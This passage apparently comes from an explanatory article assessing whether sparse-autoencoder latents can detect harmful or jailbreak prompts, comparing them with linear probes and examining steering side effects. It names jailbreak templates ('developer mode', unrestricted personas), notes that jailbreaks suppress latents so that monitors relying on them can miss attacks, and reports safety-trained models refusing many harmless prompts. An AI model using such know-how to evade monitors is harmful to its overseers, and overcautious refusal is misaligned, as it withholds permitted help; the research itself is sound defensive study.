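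Under this rule, even a latent with no preference among harms is very likely to receive multiple labels. Suppose 30 percent of prompts concern illegal activities and a latent's ten strongest activations come from ten random prompts. The chance that at least one of those prompts concerns illegal activities is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. For a category with 10 percent of the prompts, the chance is 65 percent. The table shows 98 percent for illegal activities and 65 percent for hate speech, so random selection could produce similar percentages.

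A single latent could also receive several labels because it represents something that different harms have in common. For example, a latent for giving instructions could be active on requests about drug manufacturing, identity theft and spreading rumors. The top words for one rich latent include "systems", "vulnerabilities", "instructions" and "implementing", which fit many kinds of request, including harmless ones.

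Because all 1,500 prompts were harmful, this classification can't show whether the latents distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A later test suggests that most of the latents can't make this distinction individually. A rule that blocked any prompt with at least one highly active latent blocked 92.8 percent of harmful prompts and 91.2 percent of harmless ones.

### Latents against linear probes

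Researchers who want to detect harmful requests also need to know whether the latents add anything to a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the model's own activations. Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* compares such probes with probes that use SAE latents. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

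| Model | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The latents did worse in all four models, and the gap remained with larger SAEs and more complex classifiers. Rahman attributes the gap to the way SAEs learn. If activations vary only slightly along a direction, omitting that direction adds little to the reconstruction error, so the SAE can leave it out even if it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones very well.

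The AUROC of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with that SAE or with how well the probe transfers to new data, and not just some loss of information. The largest model's perfect score is a reason to check whether the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in style or source, since a probe can rely on such differences as easily as a latent can. Still, the consistent direction of the gap is good evidence against using these SAEs as the only detector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results support this conclusion, because they found that probes also had the advantage on artificial data, where errors in human labels can't explain it.

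AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 50 percent of harmful prompts when its threshold is set to flag 1 percent of harmless ones. When one prompt in a thousand is harmful, its precision is about 5 percent. A detector with an AUROC of 0.71 would catch only about 6 percent at the same false alarm rate.

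### Side effects of steering

Comparisons and probes test what a latent's activity is associated with. Researchers can test the latent's effect on the model by steering, which means increasing or decreasing the latent's activation while the model writes its response.

Wang and colleagues steered the 50 latents they considered most relevant to safety in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying the latents' activations by 2.5 lowered the average toxicity of responses to harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28, and reducing the activations raised toxicity. An effect in both directions is good evidence that this group of latents influences the output. But the experiment measured only toxicity, and incoherent responses would also get a low toxicity score.

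This is a realistic concern. In a separate experiment, the same researchers used the latents' directions as the starting point for safety training. When asked for instructions on smuggling drugs, one of the resulting models asked about favorite superheroes and then said it didn't understand. The paper counts changing the subject and expressing confusion as forms of refusal. The answer is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognized the request as dangerous.

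In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues amplified latents associated with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. The model refused more harmful requests but did worse on tests of general ability, even on questions with no apparent connection to refusal. Either the latents affect more than refusal, or changing the activations that much disrupts other processes. A change in refusals is therefore not enough to show that a latent is specialized for refusal.

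A better experiment would also steer random latents by the same amount and measure general ability, coherence, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Such refusals can rise sharply when safety is the only goal. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts paired with safe responses, it refused an average of 56 percent of harmless prompts in five tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data reduced the average to 28 percent.

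The replication of the persona experiment included several of these checks. The researchers compared their chosen latents with 100 random ones and limited the steering strength so that the model still gave valid answers to two-choice questions. They acknowledged that a latent could still appear to affect misalignment if it simply favored answer "A". In a separate test with open-ended questions, removing the ten chosen latents significantly reduced misaligned responses without making the text less coherent. Some misaligned responses remained, so these latents account for only part of the behavior.

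### Discovery, explanation and groups of latents

Defenders of SAEs can reply that detection is the wrong test, because an SAE can reveal categories that nobody thought to label and that a probe would therefore miss. When Li and colleagues continued training their SAE on a mixture of safety-related and general text, they found latents for several jailbreak templates, including requests for a "developer mode" and instructions to adopt an unrestricted persona. Researchers can use such a latent to form a hypothesis, then collect labeled examples and train a probe to detect the pattern.

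Imperfect labels can also be good enough for choosing training data. Li and colleagues used their latents to select varied harmful prompts for a training set of 2,400 examples. Two models trained on it balanced safety and usefulness better than models trained on a set of 262,000. The researchers argue that missing a risk is worse than including some irrelevant latents. The result supports using the latents as a rough guide to variety, but this use doesn't require any one of them to be specialized.

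Rahman proposes using a probe on the model's activations to decide whether to flag a prompt, and the most active SAE latents to help explain the decision. For 98 percent of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active latents had a safety-related label. Judging how informative these explanations are would also require the percentage for harmless prompts, especially those the probe flagged by mistake. A plausible label beside a false alarm could make a reviewer more confident in the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

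Defenders can also argue that a group of latents may be selective even if its members are not. Suppose that each of ten latents is active on 40 percent of harmful prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones, and that they are independent within each kind of prompt. Flagging prompts that activate at least four of the latents would catch 62 percent of harmful prompts and falsely flag 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, precision rises from 0.8 percent for a single latent to about 38 percent for the group.

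The same words or topics can activate several real latents at once, so requiring several to be active usually reduces false alarms by less than it would if the latents were independent. In Aswal and Hudelot's experiment, requiring eight highly active latents on the same token reduced false alarms from 91.2 to 21.6 percent, which is still far too many for most uses. They searched over many rules and thresholds and reported the best ones, so the group, like a single latent, needs to be tested on prompts not used in the search.

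*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) supports the case for groups. It steers models with a small set of latents to defend against jailbreaks, and deliberately does not choose them by their descriptions. Many of the selected latents were less active when a jailbreak accompanied a harmful request, which suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing latents that the original request would activate. A monitor that relies on these latents being active could therefore miss the prompts it is meant to catch. After examining the top 25 latents in one Llama model, the paper concludes that interpreting individual latents as explanations of behavior "remains quite challenging".
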